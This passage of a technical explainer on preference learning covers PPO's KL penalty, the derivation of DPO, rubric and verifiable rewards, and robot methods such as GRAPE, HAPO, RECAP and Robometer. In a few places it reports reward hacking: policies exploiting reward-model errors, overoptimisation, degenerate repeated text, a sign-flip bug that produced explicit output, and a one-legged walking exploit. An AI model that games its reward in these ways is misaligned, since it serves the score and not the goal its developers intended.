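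PPO is demanding to run because it uses four language models: the policy, the reward model, the value function and a frozen copy of the original policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network because updates to a shared network could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

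### The KL penalty

A random policy has nothing to lose, whereas a language model can unlearn how to write. Its reward model has also seen only the kind of text that the model produced at the start of training, and its scores for anything very different are guesses. The limit in PPO does not help here, because it restricts each round separately and many small steps can still add up to a long way. So Ziegler and colleagues deducted a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the starting point. They took the idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train models on music and later on dialogue. The full reward is

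R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model (the frozen copy), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of 3.0, the policy is 20 times likelier than the reference model to produce it, and β is 0.2. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the net reward is

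3.0 − 0.2 × 3.0 = 2.4

If the policy had instead become half as likely to produce the answer, the logarithm would be −0.7 and the net reward would rise to about 3.14. A single answer can therefore receive a bonus, but the logarithm averaged over the policy's own answers is never negative. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

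Making a 100-token answer twenty times as likely takes an increase of only about 3% in the probability of each token. Ziegler and colleagues let their happy-ending policy drift much further. They adjusted β during training to hold the average logarithm of the probability ratio near 10 on continuations of only 24 tokens, which corresponds to making each token about one and a half times as likely.

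According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single answer and keeps answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task. Raters judged only whether a continuation was happy, and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic. Without it, training on an automatic happiness score produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which presumably scored high.

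A programming error at OpenAI reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty in the formula. Reversing the reward alone would have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the policy learned to produce text that scored as low as possible while staying close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The penalty had kept the text fluent, as intended, but it offers little protection when the reward is wrong.

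Even with the penalty, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary next-token training on web text into the reinforcement learning, with little effect on how much raters liked the answers. Choosing β, the penalty's weight, remains a compromise, because a high value limits improvement and a low one allows overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

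### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

By 2023, the standard method involved several large networks and an algorithm that was hard to tune. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy can learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its four-step derivation starts from the penalised reward above.

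**Write down the best policy.** For any reward r, the policy with the highest average penalised reward is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula raises the reference model's probabilities for high-scoring answers. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula in 2019 to check how close their policies came to the optimum. They could only estimate the result by sampling, because calculating Z(x) means adding up a term for every possible answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10²²⁵ possible answers of 48 tokens.

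**Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the amount that the KL penalty deducts, so at the optimum every answer to a given prompt has the same net reward, β log Z(x). If one answer scores 3.0 and nets 2.4 after the penalty, every other answer to that prompt also nets 2.4, and shifting probability from one answer to another cannot improve the policy.

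**Subtract.** The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of the preferred answer, y₁, and the rejected one, y₂:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [ π\*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log [ π\*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ]

Both scores contain the term β log Z(x), the one quantity that nobody could calculate. It depends only on the prompt, which the two answers share, so it cancels.

**Fit the policy to the choices.** Engineers now put the policy they are training, π, in place of the unknown best policy and apply the usual logarithmic penalty:

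loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log [ π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the policy later becomes 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. With β = 0.2, the difference is 0.2 × (3.00 + 0.69) = 0.74. The implied chance that a rater prefers the preferred answer to the rejected one is then 68%, and the loss is 0.39. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.13.

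Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on how badly the policy orders the pair. In the example, the weight is 0.32 when the order is right and 0.68 when it is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes, so it would be the same 0.39 if the preferred answer had become half as likely and the rejected one 80 times less likely. DPO can thus fit the raters' choices while making the preferred answers less likely.

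The derivation makes two assumptions about the environment that are easy to overlook when the method is applied to text. The first is that the policy can give every possible answer any probability. A language model can, because it alone determines which tokens appear. A robot's run depends partly on how a cup slides or a cloth folds, and training the policy cannot make those outcomes more likely. The second is that both answers start from the same prompt, which the cancellation requires. Two robot runs that begin with the dishes in different places would each have a different Z, so the terms would not cancel. The first assumption also holds less well for chatbots once they call a search engine or hold a long conversation, because other parties then write some of the text. DPO also inherits the Bradley–Terry model of how raters choose.

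Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human judges in a smaller study preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. In a task where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO for the same amount of drift, even when PPO had access to that reward. PPO was then maximising the right quantity, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. This is good evidence that DPO is easier to get working, but weaker evidence that it beats PPO when experts run PPO.

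Few people noticed at first that DPO worked well on larger models. Lambert, who helped build some of the models that changed this, says the breakthrough came in late 2023 and depended on finding a lower learning rate. DPO and its many variants then dominated openly published recipes through 2024. Lambert nevertheless thinks reinforcement learning has continued to do better where performance matters most, though he admits the reasons are hard to identify. One difference is that DPO, as first described, trains on a fixed set of answers and doesn't use ratings of the new answers the model produces.

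### What comparisons are for in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from comparisons. Comparisons are now one source of reward among several, and the main addition is rewards that a program can check. In mathematics, the program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it can run the code against tests, so nobody has to state a preference. Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in late 2024, when they released the Tülu 3 models.

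Tülu 3 is one of the few training recipes with every stage published. By Lambert's account, it used about a million examples for imitation, then about a million preference pairs, and finally about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The preference pairs mainly made the model better at conversation, with some gains in other skills. DeepSeek R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, put more emphasis on checkable answers, using reasoning problems of this kind for most of its reinforcement learning. In the last stage, reward models trained on preferences helped refine the model's responses to general requests.

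Training recipes in 2026 are more fragmented. Lambert describes a popular one in which developers first train separate expert models for different skills, then teach a single model to imitate all of them on its own output. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has nine such experts, while DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten each. The makers of the most complex models don't publish full details, so it is not publicly known how much of the training of ChatGPT or Claude uses comparisons. Lambert thinks comparisons are now mainly used to teach style and other subtle qualities that people can recognise but not easily measure. He doesn't consider this use superficial, because the way something is explained affects how much a reader learns.

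A company can also have a language model, instead of a person, pick the better of two answers, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as a response to the cost of human labels. The rest of the method stays the same, because a reward model or DPO can train on choices made by either a person or a model.

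Written rubrics are a bigger change. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one particular prompt. For a question about a child's fever, it might give 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for a correct dose and 2 for plain language. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and an answer that meets the first and last receives 7 out of 10. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison reduces all such considerations to a single choice, whereas a rubric shows which ones the answer met. A rubric can also score an answer without a second one to compare it with. However, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics depend strongly on the model that does the checking. According to the survey, the case for rubrics is strongest in tasks such as teaching, safety and explanation, where no program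 can decide whether an answer is right, while checkable rewards are cheaper and less subjective for mathematics and code.

Someone still has to write a rubric for every prompt. Two papers train a language model to do this using comparisons between answers, which earlier work used to train the model that scores the answers. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the model learns from pairs of answers that people have already compared. A rubric earns 1 if the preferred answer scores strictly higher under it, and 0 otherwise. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to emotional support conversations, but its reward grows with the margin by which the preferred reply wins.

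Early results suggest that learned rubrics work better for some requests than for others. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* measured how often the rubrics picked the answer that people had preferred. On prompts with specific instructions to follow, they did so 37% of the time when they included none of the criteria that experts had written for the same prompt, and 72% when they included three. On ordinary chat, the share stayed between 45% and 58% however many expert criteria the rubric included, which is close to guessing. Chat is also where developers would most like a substitute for comparisons, because it has no checkable answers.

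## Training robot foundation models on preferences

### Robot research in the meantime

Preference learning never left robotics. While OpenAI was applying it to text, several robotics groups were trying to make it need fewer comparisons.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed two sources of waste in the 2017 method. First, that method's policy gradient algorithms cope well with a changing reward, but they discard experience after learning from it. PEBBLE keeps all of the robot's experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from old attempts. Second, the 2017 method's early questions asked people to compare clips of random movement. In PEBBLE, the robot first explores without human input, earning a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that even the first clips people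 see are worth comparing.

PEBBLE did as well with 1,400 synthetic comparisons on three walking and running tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. The researchers then acted as raters themselves and taught the one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with the 900 the 2017 team had used. They also found that a robot could get the top score under the benchmark's hand-written reward for walking while using only one leg. The robot learned to walk on both legs after 200 human comparisons.

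Teaching robots to handle objects took far more feedback. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) pointed out that PEBBLE needed 25,000 synthetic comparisons to learn to open a drawer. At four seconds per answer, that would take a person about 28 hours. They first trained the reward model on ten earlier tasks, using a method that searches for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. On six new simulated tasks, they cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 20 and still reached nearly 100% success on almost all the tasks.

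This made human raters practical. According to *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots*, a popular summary of the work, policies reached 100% success on a window task after 64 human comparisons and 95% on closing a door after 100. With the same numbers of comparisons, PEBBLE reached 10% on the window task and 75% on the door task.

The software chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, and the two clips often looked identical to human raters. Synthetic raters don't have this problem, because a program with access to the true reward can always determine which of two almost identical arm movements is better. Hejna and Sadigh let human raters skip pairs they could not tell apart and added more randomly chosen pairs. Finally, they moved policies trained entirely in simulation to a physical Franka arm, which had to reach goals specified only by the learned reward. It stopped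 about 6 cm from the goal on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

### What came back from language models

In 2024, robotics researchers began to borrow the chatbot version of preference learning. They could because robot policies had become a kind of language model. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model with 7 billion parameters, generates movements as tokens, much as a chatbot generates text. Each action consists of seven tokens, which specify how the gripper should move, how it should turn and whether it should open or close. The model gives every possible token a probability, which is all DPO needs from the model. Engineers could also reuse the frozen reference model and the usual order of training, in which imitation comes before preferences.

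Some researchers worked on both preference learning and robot foundation models. Chelsea Finn of Stanford published a method for learning robots' rewards from demonstrations in 2016, which Christiano and colleagues cited as part of the trend they were joining. She later co-wrote DPO and two recent robot papers, *π\*0.6* by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* by Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026). Rafael Rafailov, DPO's lead author, also worked on OpenVLA. Laura Smith went from PEBBLE to *π\*0.6*, and Joey Hejna went from few-shot preference learning to Octo, another general-purpose robot policy.

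Some later papers nevertheless misdescribe the method's origins in robotics. Torne and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with proposing PPO, although Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for Atari. The mistake is understandable, because the language papers made PPO famous and Lee and colleagues had rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, under the name "Preference PPO", as a baseline for PEBBLE. *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots* reverses the order of events by introducing RLHF as the technique behind ChatGPT and adding, "Now this powerful technique can be applied to robotics."

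### GRAPE: DPO for whole runs

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, wanted robots to learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Imitation uses only successes, and the people who recorded them may have had different priorities, such as speed or safety. GRAPE starts with a copy of OpenVLA already trained to imitate demonstrations (320 in the real-robot experiments), then proceeds as follows.

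1. The policy attempts each task five times.
2. A program scores every run.
3. The best and worst runs of each task form a pair.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with a version of DPO, after which the cycle can start again.

The score has three parts:

score = 2 × success + 0.01 × log-likelihood + 0.01 × stage score

Success is 1 or 0. The log-likelihood is the log of the probability that the policy gave to its own actions, so runs in which the policy was confident score higher. For the stage score, a vision-language model splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it and putting it down. GPT-4o then writes a formula for the cost of each stage, based on the positions of key points in the image. The stage score is exp(−total cost). If two stages cost 0.2 and 0.5, the score is exp(−0.7), or about 0.50.

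Zhang and colleagues chose the weights so that the three parts would contribute about equally, but with the printed numbers they don't. Unless some costs are negative, the stage score is at most 1 and adds at most 0.01 to the total, while success adds 2. Yet in simulation, leaving out the stage score reduced average success from 43% to 37%. Either the costs or the weights differed from the description, or something else caused the drop.

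No person ranks any runs because, according to the paper, human annotation is slow and expensive. That is true for large datasets, but the real-robot training set came from only 75 runs, five for each of 15 tasks, and 30 remained after selection. One person could have ranked all 75 in an afternoon.

#### Why the physics cancels

DPO compares how probable an answer is under the policy and under the reference model. For a robot, the "answer" is a whole run, and its probability depends on the world as well as on the policy:

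P(run) = p(o₁) · π(a₁|o₁) · p(o₂|o₁, a₁) · π(a₂|o₂) · …

Here o₁ is the first observation, a₁ is the first action, π is the policy, and p is the probability that the world produces each observation. Nobody knows p, which includes, for example, the chance that a cup slips out of the gripper.

Fortunately, it isn't needed. Suppose the policy chooses a certain grasp with probability 0.6, the reference model chooses it with probability 0.3, and the cup slips from that grasp one time in ten. The probability of the grasp followed by a slip is 0.06 under the policy and 0.03 under the reference model. The ratio is 2, the same as for the grasp alone. A cup slips just as often whichever model chose the grasp, so every p appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Only the actions remain:

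log [ P(run) / P_ref(run) ] = Σ log [ π(aₜ|oₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|oₜ) ]

The loss is then the same as for text, with this sum in place of the logarithm for a whole answer:

loss = −log σ( β × [ sum for the better run − sum for the worse run ] )

Zhang and colleagues leave p out from the beginning, without comment, and arrive at the same formula.

The cancellation makes the loss computable, but training can't change the physics. If a run fails through bad luck, the loss tends to lower the probability of everything the robot did, including sensible attempts to recover. Such accidents should average out over many pairs, but may not with only about one pair per task.

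#### Why both runs need the same start

Z, the other term in DPO's derivation that has to cancel, cancels only if both runs share an instruction and a starting scene. GRAPE therefore pairs runs that start from the same state. (Its printed formula makes Z depend on the run itself, which would prevent it from cancelling, but this is presumably a mistake.) A simulator can restore a scene exactly, but in a real kitchen someone has to put everything back by hand.

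#### Results

In the real-robot test, each policy attempted 30 tasks ten times. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of the 300 attempts, OpenVLA with imitation alone in 32.3%, and OpenVLA with DPO applied to single steps in 39.3%. On the four tasks most like the training data, the success rates were 67.5%, 45% and 50%, respectively. GRAPE's overall lead of 11 points over step-by-step DPO is hard to attribute to chance, and it supports judging a run as a whole. Further rounds of training added little in simulation, where average success rose from 43.1% after one round to 44.9% after three.

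Changing the cost functions affected how safely and efficiently the robot acted. In real-world tests, a version trained for safety collided with objects in 30% of attempts, compared with 53% for a policy trained only by imitation. A version trained for efficiency needed 126 steps instead of 142, but its collision rate rose to 58%. Both versions completed more tasks than the imitation policy.

### Learning from human takeovers

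Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, thought GRAPE's pairs were impractical outside the laboratory. While a chatbot can answer the same prompt twice, a robot that has knocked over a glass cannot go back and try a different movement, so its data rarely contain a good and a bad action for exactly the same situation.

They also identified a problem with action tokens. OpenVLA's tokens stand for intervals on a continuous scale, so a wrong token can be close to the right one or far from it, whereas a language model's tokens have no such scale. If the right movement is 10 mm to the left, a token for 11 mm is nearly perfect, while one for 80 mm may send the arm into a wall. Ordinary training treats both as equally wrong. A policy can therefore give the right token a low probability and still move almost correctly, or give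 it a higher probability and move badly.

Their method, HAPO, replaces comparisons with interventions.

1. OpenVLA imitates expert demonstrations.
2. The robot works on the task while a person watches. When it gets into trouble, the person takes over with a SpaceMouse, a device for steering in three dimensions, and finishes or corrects the movement.
3. Software marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable. It marks everything else as desirable, including the person's corrections.
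4. The policy trains on these marks, and the improved policy goes back to work. It also becomes the reference model for the next round.

The demonstrations for the real-robot task contained 20 actions per second, so ten actions lasted half a second. A ten-action window is a crude way to locate the mistake, because a person needs time to notice a problem and react. The mistake may have come earlier, among the actions marked as desirable.

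#### A loss without pairs

To learn from single marks, Xia and colleagues adapted Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method for language models named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO judges each answer in the same way, instead of against a second answer. For an action a after observation o, let

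r = log [ π(a|o) / π_ref(a|o) ]

and let z be the average drift of the policy from the reference model, measured as a KL divergence. Training then maximises

- λ_D · σ(r − z) for a desirable action
- λ_U · σ(z − r) for an undesirable one

where σ is the logistic function and the λs are weights. Suppose z is 0.1 and both weights are 1. If the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to choose a desirable action, r is 0.69 and the value is σ(0.59), or 0.64. If the action was undesirable, the value is only 0.36, and halving its probability instead would raise the value to 0.69. The two kinds of action can come from different runs with different starting scenes, because the formula never subtracts one from the other.

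The weights deal with the token problem. The software converts the policy's predicted tokens back into a movement and measures how far it lies from the recorded one. It then divides this error by the total error of all the examples in the training batch. Calling the result w, the weights are

λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D · w)  and  λ_U = exp(−β_U · w)

With both βs set to 4, for illustration, a desirable action has a weight of 0.86 at w = 0.5 and 0.33 at w = 0.1, so training concentrates on good movements that the policy still gets badly wrong. An undesirable action has a weight of 0.14 at w = 0.5 and 0.67 at w = 0.1, which focuses training on mistakes that the policy is still close to making. The researchers don't penalise the gripper's token in undesirable actions, because the gripper is often closed both before and after a takeover.

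#### Results

The simulated test used four tasks, with 50 runs containing interventions for each. The real-world task, fitting a square piece onto a stick, used 20 such runs. DAgger, one of the baselines, imitates the demonstrations and the new data together. TPO is the loss used in GRAPE.

| Method | Simulation, mean of four tasks (50 trials each) | Real insertion (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40.5% | 65% |
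| DAgger | 39% | 65% |
| DPO | 37% | not tested |
| TPO | 41.5% | 75% |
| KTO | 43.5% | not tested |
| Xia and colleagues | 48% | 85% |

KTO's results on the individual tasks average 44.5%, not the printed 43.5%, which reduces the simulated lead over KTO to seven successes in 200 trials. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the evidence that the reweighting helps is weak. The poor result for DPO is also weak evidence of how DPO would perform on real comparisons, because it never trained on the robot's actual mistakes. To obtain pairs, the researchers added random noise to the policy's predicted actions and used the results as the bad examples.

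On the real task, 65% and 85% correspond to 13 and 17 successes out of 20, a difference that could also be luck. The results across more settings and tasks are more convincing. The researchers repeated the test with the stick in new positions, a different tablecloth and a stick of another colour. Over all four settings, the base policy succeeded 25 times out of 80, TPO 36 times and the new method 45 times. The new method also raised the success rate on two other real tasks, from 70% to 90% and from 85% to 100%.

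The reference model helped preserve old skills, as it does for chatbots. After training on altered versions of three simulated tasks, DAgger's success rate on the original versions fell from 39% to 31%, while KTO's stayed at 39% and the new method's rose to 45%.

In this method, people decide when to intervene and show the robot what to do instead. They don't compare two behaviours, even though the method has "preference" in its name. A takeover is more informative than a choice between two clips because it shows roughly when things went wrong and supplies a better action. It is also more demanding, since someone has to watch the robot and be able to steer it.

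### RECAP: practice without comparisons

Both GRAPE and the takeover method rest partly on the view that ordinary reinforcement learning is impractical for large VLA models. Zhang and colleagues cited the work required to collect runs and define a reward. In September 2025, Xia and colleagues added that training was unstable and that value functions, which predict how well a task will turn out, were hard to make work across many situations. Two months later, however, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a training method built around a value function.

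*π\*0.6* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained the VLA model of that name with a recipe called RECAP. The company compares the recipe to learning to assemble boxes. A beginner first gets instruction, then has a coach correct mistakes, and finally practises alone. The robot's equivalents are demonstrations, human corrections during its attempts, and runs it carries out by itself.

The value function turns this mixture into a training signal. Torne and colleagues summarise it as learning from whether runs succeeded and how much time remained until the end. Suppose it predicts that a half-folded shirt needs another 60 seconds, and ten seconds later it predicts 40. The robot is ten seconds ahead of the first prediction, so the actions in between had a positive advantage. If the prediction had risen to 70 because the robot dropped a sleeve, the advantage would have been negative.

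RECAP reduces the advantage to two values, in effect "better than expected" and "worse than expected", and gives this label to the policy as an extra input. The policy learns to imitate all the labeled data, good and bad. When engineers deploy the robot, they set the label to "better than expected". The bad runs are still useful because the policy learns from them what behavior goes with the other label.

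RECAP avoids several of the difficulties with DPO. It doesn't use pairs, so no one needs to restore the starting scene. It also doesn't need the ratio of two probabilities. Many newer VLA models generate smooth movements directly instead of choosing tokens, which makes the probability of a particular movement hard to calculate. Xia and colleagues tested only models that use tokens.

The trained model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made drinks with a professional espresso machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput (the amount of work done in a given time) and roughly halved the failure rate. These tasks are harder than placing a banana in a bowl, but the results don't show that RECAP beats preference learning, because Physical Intelligence started from a different model and used its own robots and data, and none of the preference methods described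 above were tested on the same tasks.

RECAP's main weakness is that its signal measures only success and speed. It doesn't capture whether a robot handled a plate gently or folded a shirt neatly, unless someone includes that in the definition of success. Torne and colleagues also argue that a single final outcome is too sparse a signal for long tasks on which the robot seldom succeeds. In their own method, people instead compare runs on qualities they name themselves.

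### Preference methods in 2026

Most new preference methods for VLA models have followed GRAPE in replacing the rater with a program. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, don't need the robot to move. They noticed that OpenVLA's actions depended less on the camera image in failed runs than in successful ones. To strengthen the link, they took recorded demonstrations and drew onto each image the paths that points in the scene were about to follow. The preferred answer is the recorded movement, which matches the paths, and the rejected one is a movement from another example in the same training batch.

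Both movements belong to the same image, so Z cancels, and no robot has to carry out the bad movement. But that movement is meant for another scene, a kind of mistake the policy would not make by itself. The gains were also modest. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, rose by 3.15%. On another benchmark, a related model completed an average of 4.02 tasks, up from 3.87.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothVLA*, addressed a side effect of reinforcement learning. In their tests, it made OpenVLA's movements jerkier than imitation had. They measured this as jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and defined the reward as

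reward = success × (1 − 0.2 × average jerk)

A failed run gets no reward, however smooth it is. The researchers used this reward with both DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the same instruction several times and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. On a version of LIBERO with altered instructions, lighting, backgrounds and layouts, the smoothness term raised average success from 39.2% to 44.8% with DPO and to 46.2% with GRPO. A formula has an advantage over a rater here, because small differences in jerk are probably as hard to see in a video as the torques that the 2017 experiments left out.

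In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) studied robots that describe each step before carrying it out. A separate model scores how well each description fits the movement, and the best and worst combinations form a preference pair. Training on these pairs worked about as well as ordinary supervised training and could reduce the work of annotating each step.

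These methods differ widely in how much they rely on people once the demonstrations are complete.

| Source | What decides which behaviour is better | Human judgement of the robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | success, the policy's own confidence and generated cost formulas | no rankings |
| Xia and colleagues | the timing of takeovers | yes, but no comparisons |
| *π\*0.6* | success, time remaining and corrections | yes, but no comparisons |
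| Chen and colleagues | whether a movement matches the paths drawn on the image | none |
| Li and colleagues | success and jerk | none |
| Wulff and colleagues | a model trained on human-written descriptions | none |
| Torne and colleagues | people comparing two whole runs | yes, with comparisons |

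## General reward models for robots

A reward model from 2017 served a single task. The network that scored the hopper's backflips had no input for an instruction and learned only from comparisons of attempted backflips. Teaching the same robot to hop on the spot would have required a new network and new comparisons. Even with Hejna and Sadigh's pretraining, people still had to make dozens of comparisons for each new task. That was tolerable while each policy also performed only one task. A VLA model attempts whatever task its user types, and nobody can collect new comparisons for every instruction.

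Researchers have made the robot's instruction an input to the reward model, so the same network can score attempts to "put the bowl on the table" in one kitchen and "fold the towel" in another. Early versions used a model trained on captioned images from the web to measure how well a camera image matched a written description of the goal. Newer versions are vision-language models trained further on recordings of many robots. Chatbot developers had done much the same when they built reward models from language models.

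### Five kinds of score

In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues sort 114 such methods by the question that their output answers.

| Family | Question | Typical output | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or about to fail? | a probability, or a grade for the run | 12 |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | a number from 0 to 1 | 29 |
| Relative | Which run, state or action is better? | a choice, or a score that only gives a ranking | 23 |
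| Temporal value | How well is it going from here? | seconds left, or expected future reward | 26 |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | progress together with success, for example | 24 |

People call all of these outputs "rewards", but the same event can change them in different ways. Suppose a robot has put four of five plates in a rack and then knocks one out. An outcome model should output "not done" both before and after. A progress score should fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and a relative model should score the earlier moment higher. The estimated time to completion should rise by the time it takes to fetch the plate. The expected return depends on the policy controlling the robot, so it may hardly change if that policy nearly always recovers from such slips.

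The survey includes several methods from the previous section. RECAP's value function belongs to the temporal value family, Torne and colleagues' method to the relative family, and GRAPE's ranking score to the hybrids. The survey excludes the 2017 reward model because it used no foundation model, but that model would count as relative because its scores were meaningful only relative to one another. Most of the survey's 114 methods make no comparisons, even if every hybrid does.

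A reward model used to pick the best of ten recorded runs only has to rank them correctly, but one used for reinforcement learning has to be right at every step, because the policy will exploit the steps where it is wrong. On the survey's benchmark, current models are much better at ranking whole runs than at scoring each step.

### RoboReward: a grade for each run

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two outcome models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model scores a video of a whole run from 1 to 5, based on how much of the task the robot completed.

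The researchers chose grades after an experiment in simulation. They trained reward models to predict binary success, continuous progress, or progress on a five-step scale, and used each one to train policies on three tasks. Both kinds of progress reward worked nearly as well as the true reward, while the binary reward did clearly worse. The five-step scale did about as well as the continuous one, and people find it easier to apply consistently. More accurate reward models also tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

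Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create unsuccessful runs. They changed the instructions for some videos so that the robot's actions no longer matched, for example by pairing a video of a robot putting a spoon in a pot with an instruction to put the spoon on a plate. They also cut successful videos short, so that the task was only partly finished. The training set has 45,000 runs, and people checked the labels of the 2,831 test runs.

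On this test, the 8-billion-parameter model's grades were off by 0.67 on average, and the smaller RoboReward model's were off by 0.85. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, so specialised training gave the larger RoboReward model only a tiny advantage over it. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also used the larger model's grades for reinforcement learning on a physical robot. The resulting policies succeeded more often than those trained with grades from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than those trained with rewards from people.

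### Robometer: one network with three outputs

A single grade for a whole run doesn't identify which of the policy's movements earned it. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) set out to score every frame. They started from Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it for about two days on four graphics processors. (The survey is by a different group, whose lead author is also named Liang.)

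Robometer takes an instruction and one or two videos as input. The developers insert an extra token after each frame of the first video and one more at the end of the input. Small networks attached to these tokens make the predictions. The token after a frame has access only to the instruction and the frames so far, so its score can serve as a reward while the robot is still moving. The final token has access to both videos.

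Training adds up three losses with equal weight.

- **Progress.** In a successful demonstration, frame t of T has the target t/T, so the third of eight frames should score 0.375. The model spreads its prediction over ten bins between 0 and 1. If the nearest bins are centred on 0.35 and 0.45, the target puts 75% on the first and 25% on the second, and the loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction. The average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities, gives a single score.
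- **Success.** The target is 0 until the task is complete and 1 from then on. Most frames come before completion, so training gives extra weight to the rarer ones that come after it.
- **Preference.** The model predicts which of the two videos better carries out the instruction. The loss is the same logarithmic penalty as in 2017.

Robometer's preference output differs from the Bradley–Terry model, which needs a separate score for each behaviour. Robometer processes both videos together and produces the probability directly, so it can use details that matter only in comparison, such as a lid that is closed in one video and ajar in the other. The disadvantage is that the preference output gives no score for a single video, and it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

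A policy trains on Robometer's progress and success outputs. The comparisons train a third output and affect the other two only through the layers that all three share. Comparisons defined the reward in 2017, but Robometer defines it mostly by how much of a demonstration has gone by and uses comparisons as an additional training task for the network that predicts the reward.

### Comparisons that nobody made

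No one sat down to compare videos for Robometer. Software assembles the pairs during training in three ways.

1. **Expert against failure.** The two runs share an instruction but not an outcome. A successful demonstration beats a failed attempt, and a run with a higher recorded completion score beats one with a lower score.
2. **Wrong instruction.** The software takes runs of two different tasks and picks one of the two instructions. The run that belongs to the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress target of zero, however skilful it was. Half of these pairs come from within one dataset, so that the model cannot simply recognise the laboratory.
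3. **Rewound video.** The software takes a stretch of a successful demonstration and makes a second version that runs backwards, or forwards and then partly backwards. The normal version wins. In the rewound one, a cup that had reached the shelf travels back to the table, and the progress targets fall along with it.

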